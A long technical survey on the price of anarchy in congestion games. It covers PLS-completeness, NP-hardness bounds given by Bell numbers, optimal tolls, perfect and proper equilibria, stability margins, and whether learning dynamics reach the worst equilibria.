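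PLS (polynomial local search) is a class of problems that ask for a solution instead of a yes or no. *How Easy Is Local Search?* (Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 1988) introduced the class. Every candidate solution has a value and a set of neighbours, and a polynomial-time procedure either finds a better neighbour or reports that there is none. The task is to find a local optimum, a candidate with no better neighbour. One always exists, but repeatedly moving to a better neighbour may take exponentially many steps to reach it.

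Finding a pure Nash equilibrium of a congestion game is a problem of this kind. The candidates are the outcomes, two outcomes are neighbours if they differ in one player's action, and the value is Rosenthal's potential. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in 2004 that the problem is PLS-complete, so it is as hard as any other problem in PLS.

### Equilibria as certificates

The definition of an equilibrium does not mention computation, so equilibria might conceivably solve problems that efficient algorithms cannot. In 2014 Roughgarden, in *Barriers to Near-Optimal Equilibria*, showed that they generally face the same limits. His theorem for congestion games starts from a hardness result for the minimum social cost. Suppose that a polynomial-time procedure turns every instance of some NP-complete problem into a polynomial congestion game of degree d and a number K, such that

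- if the answer is "yes", some outcome of the game costs at most K;
- if the answer is "no", every outcome costs at least R · K.

If NP ≠ coNP, the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is then at least R.

To prove this, suppose the price of anarchy is α < R, and take any pure Nash equilibrium of the game. If the answer is "yes", the equilibrium costs at most α · K, which is less than R · K. If the answer is "no", it costs at least R · K, because every outcome does. We can therefore determine the answer by checking whether a single equilibrium costs less than R · K.

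For example, suppose K is 100 and R is 1.99. If no equilibrium cost more than 1.9 times the optimum, an equilibrium costing 190 or less would prove the answer is "yes", and one costing 199 or more would prove it is "no".

The equilibrium is a valid certificate because every congestion game has one, and anyone can check it in polynomial time by comparing each player's cost with what their other actions would cost. Adding up the players' costs also takes polynomial time. The "no" instances of an NP-complete problem would therefore have certificates, so NP would equal coNP.

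This argument works even if no one can find the equilibrium quickly, but a weaker assumption is enough for equilibria that are easier to find. Roughgarden notes that one can replace NP ≠ coNP with the assumption that PLS does not contain NP for pure equilibria, because local search finds them. P ≠ NP is enough for correlated equilibria, because a polynomial-time algorithm finds them.

The strength of the bound depends on the hardness result. Roughgarden proved that it is NP-hard to approximate the minimum social cost within a factor smaller than (βd)^(d/2), for some constant β > 0. This factor is far below the exact price of anarchy, which grows roughly like (d/ln d)^(d+1).

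### How closely an algorithm can approximate the optimum

Paccagnan and Gairing (2021), in *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation*, found the exact factor. They assume that a cost function c is positive and does not fall with load, and that x · c(x) is convex, which holds for all polynomials with nonnegative coefficients. Even if every resource has the same cost function c, it is NP-hard to approximate the minimum social cost within any factor smaller than

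R(c) = sup E[Z · c(Z)] / (x · c(x)), taken over all integers x ≥ 1,

where Z is a Poisson random variable with mean x. The denominator is what a resource contributes to the social cost if it has exactly x users. The numerator is its expected contribution if the number of users varies at random around the same mean. R(c) therefore measures how much players lose by spreading themselves at random instead of evenly.

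The proof constructs games in which players either coordinate perfectly or do about as badly as if they had chosen at random. The smallest building block has two players and four resources, and the cost of each resource equals its load.

| | Player 1 uses | Player 2 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | resources 1 and 2 | resources 3 and 4 |
| Row 2 | resources 1 and 3 | resources 2 and 4 |

If both players choose the same row, every resource has one user, so the social cost is 4. If they choose different rows, one resource has two users, two resources have one user each, and one is unused, so the social cost is 6.

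Larger blocks have h players and at least h rows. Players who all choose the same row still share the resources evenly. If they all choose different rows, the loads are distributed almost like the number of successes in h independent trials, each with probability 1/h. The mean square of that number is 2 − 1/h, so the cost ratio is 3/2 for two players and 5/3 for three. As h grows, the ratio tends to 2 and the loads approach a Poisson distribution with mean 1. For other means x, each row covers every resource x times instead of once.

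A complete game contains many blocks, and each player takes part in several. Each action corresponds to a label, which determines the player's row in all of their blocks, so a choice that helps coordination in one block may hurt it in another. Choosing the labels is a version of the label cover problem. In some instances, some choice of labels makes all players agree in every block. In others, under any choice of labels, at most a tiny fraction of the blocks contain two players who agree. Telling these two kinds of instance apart is NP-hard, and their minimum social costs differ by a factor of nearly R(c).

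### From the Poisson ratio to Bell numbers

For c(x) = x^d, the numerator of R(c) is E[Z^(d+1)]. For any given value of Z, the number Z^(d+1) counts the ways to put d + 1 objects into Z boxes. We can sort these ways by which objects share a box. If the objects form i groups, there are Z(Z − 1)…(Z − i + 1) ways to assign the groups to different boxes. The expected value of this product is x^i when Z is Poisson with mean x. Writing S(d + 1, i) for the number of ways to partition d + 1 objects into i groups, we get

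E[Z^(d+1)] = Σ S(d + 1, i) · x^i, summed over i from 1 to d + 1.

Dividing by x^(d+1) gives the ratio. None of its terms increases with x, so the ratio is largest at x = 1, where it equals the total number of partitions, the Bell number B(d + 1). For quadratic costs, the ratio is 1 + 3/x + 1/x², which is 5 at x = 1.

Dobiński's formula expresses the same fact as a series. A Poisson variable with mean 1 takes the value k with probability 1/(e · k!), so

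B(d + 1) = (1/e) · Σ k^(d+1)/k!, summed over all k ≥ 0.

For d = 1, the series begins 1 + 2 + 1.5 + 0.67 + 0.21 and adds up to 2e, so B(2) = 2.

Paccagnan and Gairing also show that x^d has the largest ratio of all polynomials of degree at most d with nonnegative coefficients. The hardness factor for the whole class is therefore B(d + 1).

As with the price of anarchy, constant terms lower the factor. For a cost of ax + b, the factor is 1 + a/(a + b), which is 1.5 for x + 1 and 1.1 for x + 9. For 2^x, the ratio at mean x is 2 · (e/2)^x, which grows without limit, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee any finite factor unless P = NP.

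### Tolls that reach the same factor

The factor B(d + 1) is also achievable. Suppose a planner can charge a toll on each resource, which may depend on the resource's load. Players pay the resource's cost plus the toll, but the social cost includes only the original costs. For any η > 0, Paccagnan and Gairing design polynomial-time computable tolls under which every pure, mixed, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium costs at most (B(d + 1) + η) times the optimum.

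For costs c(x) = x, the tolls are simple enough to check by hand. The general formula reduces to a constant toll of v_e on each resource e, where v_e is the load on e in the solution to a relaxed planning problem. In this problem, each player may divide themselves between their actions in any proportions, and the planner minimises Σ (v_e² + v_e), which is the expected social cost if each load is Poisson with mean v_e. The problem is convex, so a computer can solve it to any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

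Let x_e be the loads at an equilibrium of the game with tolls. No player gains by switching to another action, so no player gains by drawing an action at random in the plan's proportions. Adding up over the players and regrouping by resource gives

Σ x_e(x_e + v_e) ≤ Σ v_e(x_e + 1 + v_e).

The products x_e · v_e cancel, which leaves Σ x_e² ≤ Σ (v_e² + v_e). The right-hand side is the minimum of the relaxed problem, so it is at most Σ (y_e² + y_e) for the loads y_e of an optimal outcome. Because loads are integers, this sum is at most 2 · Σ y_e². The cost of the equilibrium is therefore at most twice the optimum.

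In the three-player game with ratio 5/2, the plan assigns everyone their short action, so every resource has a toll of 1. If the other two players choose their long actions, a player's long action costs 5 + 3 = 8 with tolls, and their short action costs 5 + 2 = 7. The short action is better in every other case too, so the only equilibrium is the optimum.

Unless P = NP, no toll computable in polynomial time guarantees a factor below B(d + 1). With such a toll, one could compute a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, pick the lowest-cost outcome in its support, and beat the hardness bound. If NP ≠ coNP, Roughgarden's argument gives the same limit for pure equilibria alone, since a game with tolls still has a potential. The limit also applies to a planner who uses an efficient algorithm to assign every player's action, so tolls do as well as direct control in the worst case.

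Finding these tolls requires information about the whole game. Local tolls are simpler because each depends only on its resource's own cost function. The best local tolls achieve a price of anarchy of 2.012 for affine costs and 5.101 for quadratic costs, compared with 2 and 5 for tolls that use the whole game. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2023) proved in *The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games* that local tolls minimising the price of anarchy make the price of stability equal to it. For affine costs, these tolls improve the guarantee for the worst equilibrium from 2.5 to 2.012 but worsen the guarantee for the best one from 1.577 to 2.012. Tolls that charge players for the extra cost they impose on others instead make some optimal outcome an equilibrium, but they raise the price of anarchy above its value without tolls.

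### Why perfect equilibria are hard to certify

Every affine congestion game has a potential minimiser, and any such minimiser is an equilibrium with cost at most 1.577 times the optimum. This is consistent with the hardness factor of 2 because finding a potential minimiser is NP-hard, since a polynomial-time algorithm for it would approximate the optimum within a factor smaller than 2. Roughgarden's argument does not apply to potential minimisers because there is no known way to check quickly that an outcome minimises the potential over all outcomes.

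Perfect equilibria pose a similar problem, because checking whether a pure outcome is perfect is NP-hard, even with three players who always receive the same payoff. The proof by Anagnostides and colleagues starts from a game in which two team members, who randomise independently, play against an adversary. For suitable numbers r and δ, it is NP-hard to tell whether the team can hold the adversary's expected payoff to at most r − δ or the adversary can get at least r + δ whatever the team does.

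Now give all three players the same payoff and let each of them either stay out or enter and choose an original action. Their common payoff is

- r if neither team member enters;
- r − δ/2 if exactly one team member enters;
- r if both team members enter and the adversary stays out;
- the adversary's payoff in the original game if all three enter.

Consider the outcome in which everyone stays out. The adversary's choice matters only if both team members enter by mistake. Since one sequence of vanishing mistakes is enough for perfection, we may choose how the team members err. If the team can hold the adversary to r − δ, we choose mistakes that do so, and staying out is best. If it cannot hold the adversary below r + δ, entering is better whatever the mistakes are, and the outcome is not perfect. Checking perfection is therefore at least as hard as working out how well the team can do. (In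 the printed proof, the penalty of δ/2 applies only if the adversary stays out. The adversary would then always prefer to enter, so the penalty has to apply in both cases.)

The theorem means that one cannot simply replace "Nash" with "perfect" in Roughgarden's proof, which requires a polynomial-time check. It does not show that checking is hard in polynomial congestion games, because the payoffs in its games are arbitrary. With two players, one can check perfection in polynomial time by linear programming, but Hansen and Lund proved in 2018 that checking whether an equilibrium is proper is already NP-complete.

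Finding a perfect equilibrium can still be easier than recognising one. Similarly, anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore search for a particular kind of perfect equilibrium that comes with its own certificate.

### Local search with symbolic mistakes

The search uses the game of intentions from the existence proof, in which players make each unintended choice with probability ε. The goal is to find an outcome where, for all sufficiently small ε, no player can lower the expected potential by changing their intention.

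Anagnostides and colleagues keep ε as a symbol in this search, because a particular value, such as 0.001, might be too large for the game at hand.

1. **Compute the expected potential as a polynomial in ε.** With n players its degree is at most n. A computer can evaluate it at n + 1 values, such as 0, 1, …, n, and recover the coefficients by interpolation. Most of these values are not probabilities, but the polynomial is still well defined there.
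2. **Compare polynomials coefficient by coefficient.** Of two different polynomials, the smaller one for all sufficiently small ε > 0 is the one with the smaller coefficient at the lowest power of ε where they differ. The constant terms come first, and if they are equal the coefficients of ε decide, and so on.
3. **Turn each polynomial into a single number.** The definition of PLS requires numerical values. One can write the suitably scaled coefficients one after another, like the digits of a large integer, with the constant term first. Comparing these integers gives the same result as comparing the polynomials.
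4. **Look for an improving switch.** For every player and every alternative action, compute the new polynomial and compare it with the current one. If none is smaller, the outcome is a local optimum and therefore a perfect equilibrium.

Each step takes polynomial time, so finding a pure perfect equilibrium is in PLS. It is PLS-complete because every pure perfect equilibrium is a pure Nash equilibrium, and finding a pure Nash equilibrium is already PLS-complete.

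The three-player affine game shows how the comparison works. Suppose that all players intend their long actions. If one of them changes their intention to the short action, the expected potential changes by

−4ε + 8ε².

The constant term is zero because the two actions tie when nobody makes a mistake. The coefficient of ε is negative, so the switch is an improvement and the search leaves the bad equilibrium. If the short action also includes a private resource of cost δ, the change is

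δ − (4 + 2δ)ε + 8ε².

The constant term is now positive, so the switch is not an improvement, no matter how small δ is. The bad equilibrium is then a local optimum, as expected of a strict equilibrium.

For proper equilibria, players choose rankings of their actions instead of single actions. Ten actions have more than three million rankings, but a computer can find a player's best ranking without trying them all, by sorting the cost polynomials to list the actions from lowest expected cost to highest. Finding a pure proper equilibrium is therefore also PLS-complete.

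Each switch takes polynomial time, but the search can need far more or far fewer switches than the ordinary search. Anagnostides and colleagues construct games with common payoffs in which ordinary best responses always reach a Nash equilibrium after polynomially many switches, while best responses with symbolic mistakes can take exponentially many. In these games, groups of three players vote on the variables of a hard local-search problem. Once a group is unanimous, no single member can change its decision, so the ordinary search soon stops. With mistakes, each vote has a small chance of being decisive, so the search has to solve the underlying problem. In other games, ordinary best responses can be slow even though best responses with mistakes are fast.

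The search with mistakes is provably fast for some congestion games. In symmetric matroid games, where all players choose from the bases of the same matroid, it takes at most n² · m · r switches, where n is the number of players, m is the number of resources and r is the size of each basis. In the simplest such game, every player picks one resource from a common list.

### The bound for perfect and proper equilibria

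The last step combines the local search with the hardness theorem. Suppose the price of anarchy of pure perfect equilibria for degree d is α < B(d + 1), and let R lie strictly between α and B(d + 1). Paccagnan and Gairing's theorem implies that there are games for which it is NP-hard to tell whether the minimum social cost is at most K or at least R · K.

Any local optimum of the search with symbolic mistakes is a perfect equilibrium, so it costs at most α · K if the minimum is at most K. If the minimum is at least R · K, the local optimum also costs at least R · K. Its cost therefore distinguishes the two cases, and we can check that it is a local optimum by trying every switch. Both "yes" and "no" answers would then have certificates, so NP would equal coNP. The same argument works for proper equilibria. Anagnostides and colleagues conclude that if NP ≠ coNP, the price of anarchy of pure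 perfect equilibria and of pure proper equilibria is at least B(d + 1) − η for every η > 0.

This proof requires only that every game has at least one local optimum of this search and that all local optima are perfect equilibria. It does not require a way to recognise an arbitrary perfect equilibrium. Some perfect equilibria are not local optima, because they remain stable only under mistakes with unequal probabilities, and such equilibria may be hard to verify.

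| Degree d | Lower bound B(d + 1) | Exact value for all Nash equilibria | Bound as a share of the exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 80% |
| 2 | 5 | 9.583 | 52% |
| 3 | 15 | 41.54 | 36% |
| 4 | 52 | 267.6 | 19% |
| 5 | 203 | 1,514 | 13% |

At degree 10 the bound is 678,570, less than 1 per cent of the exact value of about 89 million. It still shows that requiring equilibria to be perfect does not keep the ratio small at high degrees. Anagnostides and colleagues summarise the bound's growth as d^Ω(d), meaning that it is at least d^(κd) for some constant κ > 0.

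### Comparison with explicit constructions

A better hardness theorem cannot close the gap in the table. Paccagnan and Gairing's tolls also yield a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the minimum social cost within B(d + 1) + η. Approximating it within any larger factor is therefore not NP-hard unless P = NP, so the method cannot prove a lower bound above B(d + 1) for these games. Anagnostides and colleagues expected that an explicit construction would give a higher bound. Adding a small private cost to each player's optimal action, as in the construction of strict equilibria, gives a higher bound for every degree and reaches the full Nash value without any assumption about NP.

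An explicit game also shows why the equilibrium is inefficient, whereas the hardness proof shows only that some game among those it produces has an inefficient equilibrium, without identifying which. The games it produces are also very large. For a block with ten players and ten rows whose cost ratio is within 0.1 of its ideal value, the general existence result of Paccagnan and Gairing requires more than ten million resources, compared with six in the explicit game with ratio 5/2.

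The proof for refined equilibria also requires the input to list every player's actions, so that a computer can try them all. A road network, however, may have exponentially many routes. Anagnostides and colleagues extend the search for perfect equilibria to such games, using a different model of mistakes, but the hardness theorem has no counterpart for networks. When all players share an origin and a destination, none is possible unless P = NP, because solving a minimum-cost flow problem gives the exact minimum social cost. The method then gives no bound above 1, although the price of anarchy for Nash equilibria in these networks is 5/2 for affine costs.

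The method is also limited for types of equilibrium that some games lack, such as strict or strong equilibria, because these might exist only in games whose optimum is easy to find. Roughgarden gives an example from auctions that sell all items at the same time, with each item going to the highest bidder, who pays their own bid. Pure equilibria of these auctions are optimal whenever they exist, although the underlying allocation problem is hard.

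The method's main advantage is that it works for any player costs under which an equilibrium exists and can be checked. An explicit example, by contrast, can fail after small changes to the players' costs. In the three-player game, a toll of 1 on every resource lowers the ratio from 5/2 to 1, so the game gives only a trivial lower bound for games with tolls. The method's bound of 2 for affine costs still holds because the tolls do not change the social cost. By the same reasoning, it holds for perfect and proper equilibria under any tolls computable in polynomial time.

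With this method, proving a lower bound of B(d + 1) for a new refinement only requires a local search that works in every game and whose local optima all satisfy the refinement's definition. Conversely, if NP ≠ coNP, any refinement that guarantees a ratio below B(d + 1) must select equilibria that are hard to certify in some games, as the minimisers of the potential appear to be.

In auctions, a similar argument needs no unproved assumption. Roughgarden (2015), in *Lower Bounds in Algorithmic Game Theory*, considers bidders who each know only their own valuations, so the obstacle is the amount of information they would have to exchange. If no set of items is worth more to a bidder than its parts are worth separately, guaranteeing substantially more than half of the maximum total value requires communication exponential in the number of items. A short description of an approximate equilibrium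 could serve as a certificate, since each bidder can check their own part of it privately. The worst equilibria of simple auctions therefore achieve no more than about half of the maximum. This argument does not carry over to congestion games, where the input already contains all the costs and the difficulty is computational.

### Open problems

Paccagnan and Gairing leave open whether their hardness result extends to network congestion games. For players with different weights, the hardness bound still applies and can be strengthened, but the best possible tolls are unknown. They also ask whether other interventions, such as giving players information, can do as well as tolls.

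For refined equilibria, Anagnostides and colleagues ask whether their fast algorithms for perfect equilibria extend to proper ones, and whether matroid games remain easy when players have different sets of actions. Mixed equilibria are harder to analyse, and it is still unknown how hard it is to compute an exact mixed Nash equilibrium, or a mixed perfect or proper one, in a general potential game. Small numerical mistakes cannot reliably replace symbolic ones in that setting. In a family of potential games with 4n + 1 players and two actions each, the game with mistakes has an equilibrium far from every Nash equilibrium of the original game, even when the probability of a mistake is as small as 1/2^(2^n).

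## Judging whether players would reach the worst equilibria

An equilibrium counts towards the price of anarchy even if players would almost never reach it. Piliouras and colleagues show that in the standard affine examples, common learning rules lead players away from the worst equilibrium. How much this weakens the bounds depends on whether the same happens in games that nearly attain them.

### Why players must be indifferent

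Hill and colleagues proved that in any game that attains the bound, each player's cost at the worst equilibrium equals the cost of switching alone to their optimal action. With tolls, the result requires each toll to depend linearly on its resource's cost function and on nothing else.

The proof uses the linear program for worst cases, with a separate equilibrium condition for each player.

1. The dual program has a multiplier ν_i ≥ 0 for each player's equilibrium condition. It also has a number ρ, whose best value is 1 divided by the price of anarchy and therefore positive.
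2. Every possible pattern of users gives one dual condition. Take a resource that only player i uses, and only at equilibrium. Without tolls its condition is ν_i · c(1) ≥ ρ · c(1), so ν_i is positive.
3. By complementary slackness, a condition with a positive multiplier holds with equality in every optimal solution. Staying and switching therefore cost player i the same.

A direct argument leads to the same conclusion. If a player strictly prefers their equilibrium action by some amount, we can add a private resource with that cost to the action. The equilibrium remains an equilibrium and its cost rises, while the optimum costs the same, so the original game did not attain the bound. For example, the three-player game with a private cost of 0.1 on each short action has a ratio of 5/2.1, or 2.38. Adding 0.1 to each long action makes the players indifferent again and raises the ratio to 5.1/2.1,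 or 2.43.

### The stability margin

To measure how strongly players prefer an equilibrium s to their actions in an optimal outcome s*, Hill and colleagues use the stability margin

S = Σ [ C_i(s*_i, s_−i) − C_i(s) ] / C(s).

The numerator is the total extra cost players would incur if each switched alone to their action in the optimal outcome. If a game has several worst equilibria or optimal outcomes, the largest value is used.

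Seaton and Brown had already derived an upper bound from the margin in 2023, for games without tolls. The definition of S and the smoothness inequality give

(1 + S) · C(s) = Σ C_i(s*_i, s_−i) ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s),

so the ratio is at most λ/(1 − μ + S), or 1 if that is larger. For affine costs the bound is 5/(2 + 3S). At a margin of 0.1, where switching would cost players 10 per cent more in total, it is 2.17 instead of 2.5.

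An equilibrium with a large margin must be efficient, but one with a small margin can be efficient too. In the four-driver example, if the wide road takes 4.5 minutes, all four drivers use the narrow road, for a total of 16 minutes. Two of them would each take half a minute longer if they moved to the wide road. The margin is 1/16, which gives a bound of 2.29, but the actual ratio is 16/13, or about 1.23.

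Hill and colleagues replace the formula with a linear program. It adds one condition to the program for worst cases, that the players' total loss from switching is at least S. They leave open whether the resulting bound is tight, but a variant of the three-player game shows that it is for affine costs without tolls. In this variant, each h costs (1 − S)x and each g costs (1 + 4S)x, for a margin S below 1.

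- If all players choose their long actions, each pays 4(1 − S) + (1 + 4S) = 5.
- A player who switched alone would pay 3(1 − S) + 2(1 + 4S) = 5 + 5S, so the margin is exactly S.
- If all choose their short actions, each pays 2 + 3S, which is the optimum.

The ratio is 5/(2 + 3S), so no method can improve on this formula for affine games with three or more players. At higher degrees, the linear program can give a better bound because the best λ and μ depend on S. For quadratic costs, λ = 115/19 and μ = 7/19 are best up to S = 1/8. Above that, the loads that determine the best constants are 1 and 2 instead of 2 and 3, so the constants become 23/7 and 5/7 and the bound becomes 23/(2 + 7S).

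| Margin S | Affine costs | Quadratic, original constants | Quadratic, best constants | Cubic costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 9.58 | 9.58 | 41.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.17 | 8.27 | 8.27 | 33.7 |
| 0.2 | 1.92 | 7.28 | 6.76 | 28.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 5.35 | 4.18 | 19.2 |

Hill and colleagues solved their program numerically for degrees 1 to 5 without tolls, and for every degree they plotted a bound below the earlier one at some margins. For degree 1, the game above rules out a real improvement at margins below 1, so the gap in that plot may come from the approximate λ and μ, which they found by grid search. They also compared four toll schemes for eight players with cubic costs: no tolls, the best local tolls, the best local tolls that ignore load, and tolls that charge players for the delay they cause others. The bound falls as the margin grows under all four schemes, so a planner can benefit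 from the margin without knowing it when setting the tolls.

They conclude that equilibria at the bound need fine-tuning and are likely to be rare. The argument is convincing for the exact value but much weaker for nearby values, since the variant above still has a ratio of 2.46 with a margin of 0.01.

### The worst equilibrium as a maximum of the potential

Ties also affect what happens when players adjust their behaviour over time. In the original three-player game, let q_i be the probability that player i chooses the short action. The expected value of Rosenthal's potential is

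Φ = 12 − 2(q_1·q_2 + q_1·q_3 + q_2·q_3).

If everyone chooses the long action, Φ is 12, its maximum. It is still 12 if one player chooses the short action, and falls once two do. At the optimum it is 6. The worst equilibrium therefore maximizes the potential, even though players who reduce their own costs also reduce the potential.

Piliouras and colleagues consider continuous-time learning rules that lower the potential whenever play is not at rest. If all players start with a positive probability of each action, the potential starts below 12 and can never rise to 12, so play cannot approach the worst equilibrium. The four-player quadratic game has the same property, because there too the long action costs more than the short one whenever another player chooses the short action.

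In the road network with four drivers and three junctions, by contrast, the worst equilibrium has a potential of 8 and the optimum has 4. The potential is 9 when only drivers 1 and 3 take their direct roads, and also when only drivers 2 and 4 do. The equilibrium is therefore a saddle, like a mountain pass with higher ground on two sides and lower ground on the others.

Saddles are typical because players are indifferent. If every player is indifferent between two actions, the potential is flat to first order. A player's advantage from switching does not depend on their own probabilities, so the matrix of second derivatives has only zeros on its diagonal, and its eigenvalues add up to zero. Unless all the eigenvalues are zero, at least one is positive and at least one is negative, so the potential curves up in one direction and down in another. In the three-player game, the upward directions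 would require negative probabilities, so only the downward ones remain.

For the road network, Piliouras and colleagues prove that the set of starting points leading to the worst equilibrium has zero volume when players follow one family of learning rules, which includes gradient descent. For a wider family of rules, they prove only that the equilibrium is unstable. They expect the same geometry in worst-case games with other cost functions, but have no general theorem.

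Players can also take a long time to leave an unstable equilibrium. Under replicator dynamics, an action's probability changes in proportion to both its current value and its cost advantage over the player's average. If all three players start with a probability q of choosing the short action, then q grows at the rate 4q²(1 − q). It takes about 26 units of time to rise from 0.01 to one half, and about 250 from 0.001. Under gradient descent, which does not scale the change by the action's current probability, the rise from 0.01 to one half takes about one unit. We therefore need to specify the learning rule and the time available before we can rule out an outcome in practice.

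### After a small perturbation

Adding a small private cost to each short action makes the worst equilibrium strict, so play that starts close enough converges to it. Piliouras and colleagues claim that this equilibrium still attracts only a negligible set of starting points, but they argue for this in one paragraph and don't prove it.

For gradient descent in the three-player game, we can calculate the size of the set. With a private cost of δ, player 1's probability of choosing the short action changes at a rate proportional to 2(q_2 + q_3) − δ, so the sum s of the three probabilities changes at a rate proportional to 4s − 3δ. If s starts below 3δ/4, it shrinks to zero and everyone ends up choosing the long action; if it starts above, everyone ends up choosing the short one. No probability can fall below zero, but this limit does not change the outcome. The starting points with s below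 3δ/4 form a corner of the unit cube with volume (3δ/4)³/6, or about 0.07δ³.

| Private cost δ | Ratio at the worst equilibrium | Share of starting points that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.38 | 0.007% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 1.67 | 7% |

The claim is therefore correct for this game. The ratio is near 5/2 only when the region of attraction is tiny, and it falls as the region grows.

The pattern does not extend to all affine games. In one counterexample, each player has one short action, with δ = 0.1, and 200 versions of the long action that differ only in a private resource with zero cost, as routes might differ in a negligible stretch of road. As long as every player's probability of choosing the short action is below δ/4 = 0.025, the long versions have lower cost, and both gradient descent and replicator dynamics reduce that probability further. If each player's starting probabilities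 are drawn uniformly from all probability distributions over the 201 actions, a given player starts below 0.025 with probability 1 − 0.975^200, or 99.4 per cent. All three players do so with probability 98 per cent, so at least 98 per cent of starting points lead to a ratio of 2.38.

With a smaller δ and enough versions, nearly all starting points lead to a ratio near 5/2. The size of a region of attraction depends on how the modeller lists the actions and chooses the starting distribution, and neither choice follows from the players' incentives.

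### Average-case ratios

*Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games* (Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues, 2024) weights each equilibrium by the share of starting points from which learning leads to it. In games with payoffs, its average price of anarchy is the highest possible total payoff divided by the average total payoff that learning reaches. In games with costs, the ratio is the average total cost that learning reaches divided by the lowest possible total cost.

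Such an average makes sense only if learning converges. Sakos and colleagues prove that in almost all potential games, play converges to a Nash equilibrium from any start that gives every action positive probability. Their result holds for a family of continuous-time learning rules that includes gradient descent and replicator dynamics. The exceptions are games with degenerate equilibria, such as those in which a player would do equally well with an action they never use. The standard worst-case congestion games are among these exceptions.

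In their main example, two players each choose between two actions. Both receive 1 if they both choose the first action, w > 1 if they both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. The best equilibrium gives the players w times as much as the worst, so the worst-case ratio grows without limit as w increases. Under gradient descent, play reaches the worse equilibrium only if the players' initial probabilities of choosing the second action add up to less than 2/(w + 1), which is true for a share 2/(w + 1)² of starting points. For w = 10, this share is 1.7 per cent, and the average ratio is 1.015, compared with a worst-case ratio of 10.

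More generally, Sakos and colleagues prove that the average ratio under gradient descent is at most 2 for a class of symmetric games with two players and two actions. According to their slides, the equilibrium with the highest payoffs must also be risk-dominant, which in these games means that its action is the better choice against an opponent who picks at random. In experiments with larger games, the average ratio was typically about 1.2.

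The average also depends on the learning rule. For w = 2, gradient descent reaches the better equilibrium from 77.8 per cent of starting points. Piliouras and colleagues calculate 73.6 per cent for replicator dynamics in a congestion game with the same incentives. Sakos and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches the equilibrium with the higher payoffs more often than replicator dynamics exactly when that equilibrium is risk-dominant.

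The average ratio, like the price of anarchy, changes when a constant is added to every player's cost, even though this does not affect behaviour. In the congestion game, which needs cost functions with negative constant terms, each player's cost is 1 at the better equilibrium and 2 at the worse one. The average ratio under replicator dynamics is 0.736 + 0.264 · 2 = 1.26. Subtracting 0.99 from each player's cost in every outcome reduces these costs to 0.01 and 1.01 and raises the average ratio to about 27.

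For affine costs with nonnegative coefficients, the average ratio is at most 5/2, because every equilibrium satisfies that bound. If the starting distribution is uniform, the game with many versions of the long action shows that no smaller upper bound holds for the whole class. An average-case ratio can therefore describe a particular game with a justified starting distribution, but it does not give a better general guarantee.

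### Poor equilibria that learning does reach

Learning can also stop at equilibria that are not perfect. Anagnostides and colleagues give a potential game with two players and two actions each. Every outcome in which the row player chooses the first row is a Nash equilibrium, but only one of these equilibria is perfect. In their plot of gradient descent from four starting points, play often ends at equilibria with much lower total payoffs than the perfect one. When they require every action to have a probability of at least 0.01, play converges to the perfect equilibrium. The four plotted paths do not measure how common the problem is.

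A small affine congestion game has the same structure and can be calculated exactly. Resource f has cost x and resource g has cost 2x. Player 1 chooses f or g. Player 2 chooses either both f and g or a private resource with cost 4.

| | Player 2 uses both | Player 2 uses the private resource |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 uses f | 2 and 4 | 1 and 4 |
| Player 1 uses g | 4 and 5 | 2 and 4 |

The cells list player 1's cost and then player 2's. Player 1 always prefers f. Player 2 is indifferent if player 1 uses f, and prefers the private resource if player 1 uses g. Using both resources is therefore weakly dominated for player 2, and the only perfect equilibrium is the optimum, which has a total cost of 5.

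Let r be the probability that player 1 uses g, and c the probability that player 2 uses both resources. Under gradient descent, r falls at the rate 1 + c and c falls at the rate r, so player 2 learns to avoid the shared resources only while player 1 still sometimes uses g, and player 1 soon stops. The quantity (1 + c)² − r² stays constant throughout. From r = 0.4 and c = 0.5, play stops at r = 0 and c = 0.446, with an expected total cost of 5.446. Only 15 per cent of starting points lead to the optimum, and the rest lead to equilibria that are not perfect.

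If player 1 always plays g with probability at least 0.01, then c continues to fall, but only at a rate of 0.01. Player 1 settles on f in less than a third of a unit of time, but player 2 takes more than 40 units longer to give up the shared resources.

The equilibria that learners reach therefore differ from the perfect ones, so a bound for perfect equilibria does not predict what learners will do. The strict version of the three-player game has a bad equilibrium that is perfect, yet gradient descent rarely reaches it. In the game with f and g, gradient descent usually reaches bad equilibria that are not perfect.

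### Learning steps that are too large

Continuous-time learning moves in infinitesimal steps. With larger steps, players can overshoot an equilibrium and never settle, and their cost can exceed the bound that holds for any equilibrium.

Piliouras and colleagues analyse a nonatomic game in which one unit of traffic splits between two identical roads with cost x^d. An even split is both the equilibrium and the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1. Traffic adjusts by the multiplicative weights update, which each day multiplies the share on each road by e^(−a · cost) and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. The step size a determines how strongly traffic responds to the previous day's costs.

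If a is below 2^(d+1)/d, play that starts close enough to the even split converges to it. If a is larger, almost every starting point leads to a two-day cycle in which most of the traffic switches roads each day. As a grows, the cost of this cycle approaches 2^d times the optimum.

| Degree d | Step size at which the even split becomes unstable | Limit of the cycle's cost, relative to the optimum | Largest ratio at any nonatomic equilibrium |
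|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 5.33 | 8 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 2.15 |

For degree 4 and a = 10, 99.2 per cent of the traffic takes one road one day and the other road the next. The total cost is 0.962 every day, which is 15.4 times the 0.0625 for an even split.

This does not contradict the guarantee for no-regret learning, because these players' average regret stays at about 0.477 per day however long the cycle continues. A driver who stayed on one road would find it crowded every other day and have an average cost of 0.485, about half the typical driver's 0.962. The general inequality from the smoothness proof still holds if we include this regret, since it allows an average cost of up to 2.15 · (0.0625 + 0.477) = 1.16, which is more than 0.962.

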